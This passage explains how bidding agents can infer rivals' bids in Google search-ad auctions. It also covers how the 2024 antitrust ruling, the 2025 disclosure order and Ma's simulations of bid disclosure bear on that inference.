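Where an advertiser still sets its own bids, an agent can vary them and observe the results, but it recovers a distribution of prices for each rival, whereas TacTex recovered a single price. Suppose the shop bids $1.50 for a week, and a named rival ranks above it in 40% of the auctions where both ads appear (the rival's "position above rate"). The next week the shop bids $2.50 and the rate is 10%. In roughly 30% of those auctions, then, the rival's price, meaning the bid the shop would need to rank above it, was between $1.50 and $2.50. Four or five weeks at different bids would give a rough distribution for that rival.

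I would not rely much on the second decimal. A higher bid also brings the shop's ad into auctions it used to miss, so the two rates cover different sets of searches, and the rival may have changed its target in between.

An agent can still learn the exact price of a click by splitting its report by hour and finding an hour with only one click. TacTex's method of setting its spending limit equal to its bid works badly on Google, which treats a daily budget as an average and may spend up to twice that amount on a busy day.

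Under automated bidding, the agent can vary only the target. If it raises the target cost per sale from $40 to $50, every bid rises by about a quarter, and the agent learns how many more sales the higher target brings and at what cost, but almost nothing about any one rival. Google's experiments feature divides a campaign's traffic between two settings over the same weeks, which makes such comparisons cleaner than the one Kitts and LeBlanc could make in 2003. It could also compare an agent that probes with one that doesn't, but there seems to be no recent published live test of what probing or inferring rivals' bids earns on a search engine.

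### Hidden settings and the antitrust case

All these inferences assume that a change in price comes from a change in somebody's bid. In August 2024 the court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Part of its reasoning was that Google had for years raised the price of text ads by adjusting its auctions, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuation. The court called these changes "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks".

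The 2024 opinion described several adjustments. One was squashing, which narrowed the gap between the leading ad's score and the runner-up's, so the leader paid more. Another put ads with similar scores in random order, which gave the leading advertiser a reason to bid higher to protect its position.

Squashing can mislead an agent that infers rivals' bids from the prices it pays. In the first example of weighted ranking, an advertiser with a 5% click rate paid $1.80 because the ad below it had a bid of $3.00 and a click rate of 3%. If the engine treats that 3% as 3.2% without disclosing it, the price rises to $1.92, the same as if the rival had raised its bid to $3.20. In the ad auction game, the server announced its squashing number before the first day, so TacTex never faced this problem.

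Random ordering makes the price points inexact. A bid one cent above a rival's no longer always wins the higher place, and a bid one cent below sometimes does. This makes bid jamming risky, since the jammer will sometimes win the place it was trying to make expensive.

The plaintiffs asked for a remedy that would have helped agents considerably. For each ad shown, whether or not it was clicked, Google would have had to report the query, the ad's position on the page, the cost of any click and other data. In the opening section's example, a rival cut its bid at midday, producing an average price of $1.30 that nobody had bid. Records of individual ads would have shown the two actual prices, $1.40 and $1.20, and when the price changed.

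The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused. Google already supplied all but one of the listed figures in combined form, and a Google executive testified that separate records would cause an "explosion" of data. The judge accepted that advertisers would benefit from more data but saw no convincing evidence that the data would increase competition between search engines, which was the purpose of the remedy.

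The judge did order Google to disclose some changes to the auction. The plaintiffs had wanted a monthly report of every change, which could have meant thousands a year, so the court limited the duty to changes that meet certain parameters, such as an expected price increase above some threshold. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), filed on December 5, requires Google to report these changes to the plaintiffs and to a technical committee. For each change, Google must supply its public notice or explain why none is necessary.

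Google does not have to disclose experiments, which it usually runs on a fraction of its traffic, until they lead to a lasting change. An agent whose keywords fall into an experiment may therefore see prices move without any notice explaining why. The disclosures cover the auction's rules but not the bids, so they can help an agent rule out a rule change as the cause of a higher price but cannot confirm that rivals raised their bids.

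Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the finding reversed (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, October 2026), and a reversal would also undercut the order to disclose auction changes. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the court's remedies order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

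### Would advertisers gain from seeing more?

Google publishes no bids, unlike Overture, which published all of them. *Learning from Turtles* (Ma, 2016) uses simulated GSP auctions to compare three policies across this range. Under no disclosure, the search engine tells bidders nothing about each other's bids; under partial disclosure, it announces statistics about the bids; and under perfect disclosure, it announces all the bids from the previous round.

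Each simulated advertiser chose its best reply either to its rivals' latest bids (Cournot learning) or to all their past bids (fictitious play). Ma ran the auctions with bidders who shared a rule and with bidders who did not. Ma also varied how click values were distributed, whether those values were related across advertisers, and how fast clicks fell from one position to the next.

The search engine earned the most under partial disclosure, which gave bidders some information about each other. The surplus, the total value that the auction creates for the engine and the advertisers together, changed little between disclosure policies, so partial disclosure probably left advertisers as a group with less money than the alternatives did.

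That result concerns information that everybody receives. Ma's comparison does not measure how much an agent gains by working out its rivals' bids while they remain ignorant of its own. The bidders also followed fixed learning rules and aimed at their own profit, so none of them used the published bids to jam a rival, as some of Overture's customers apparently did.
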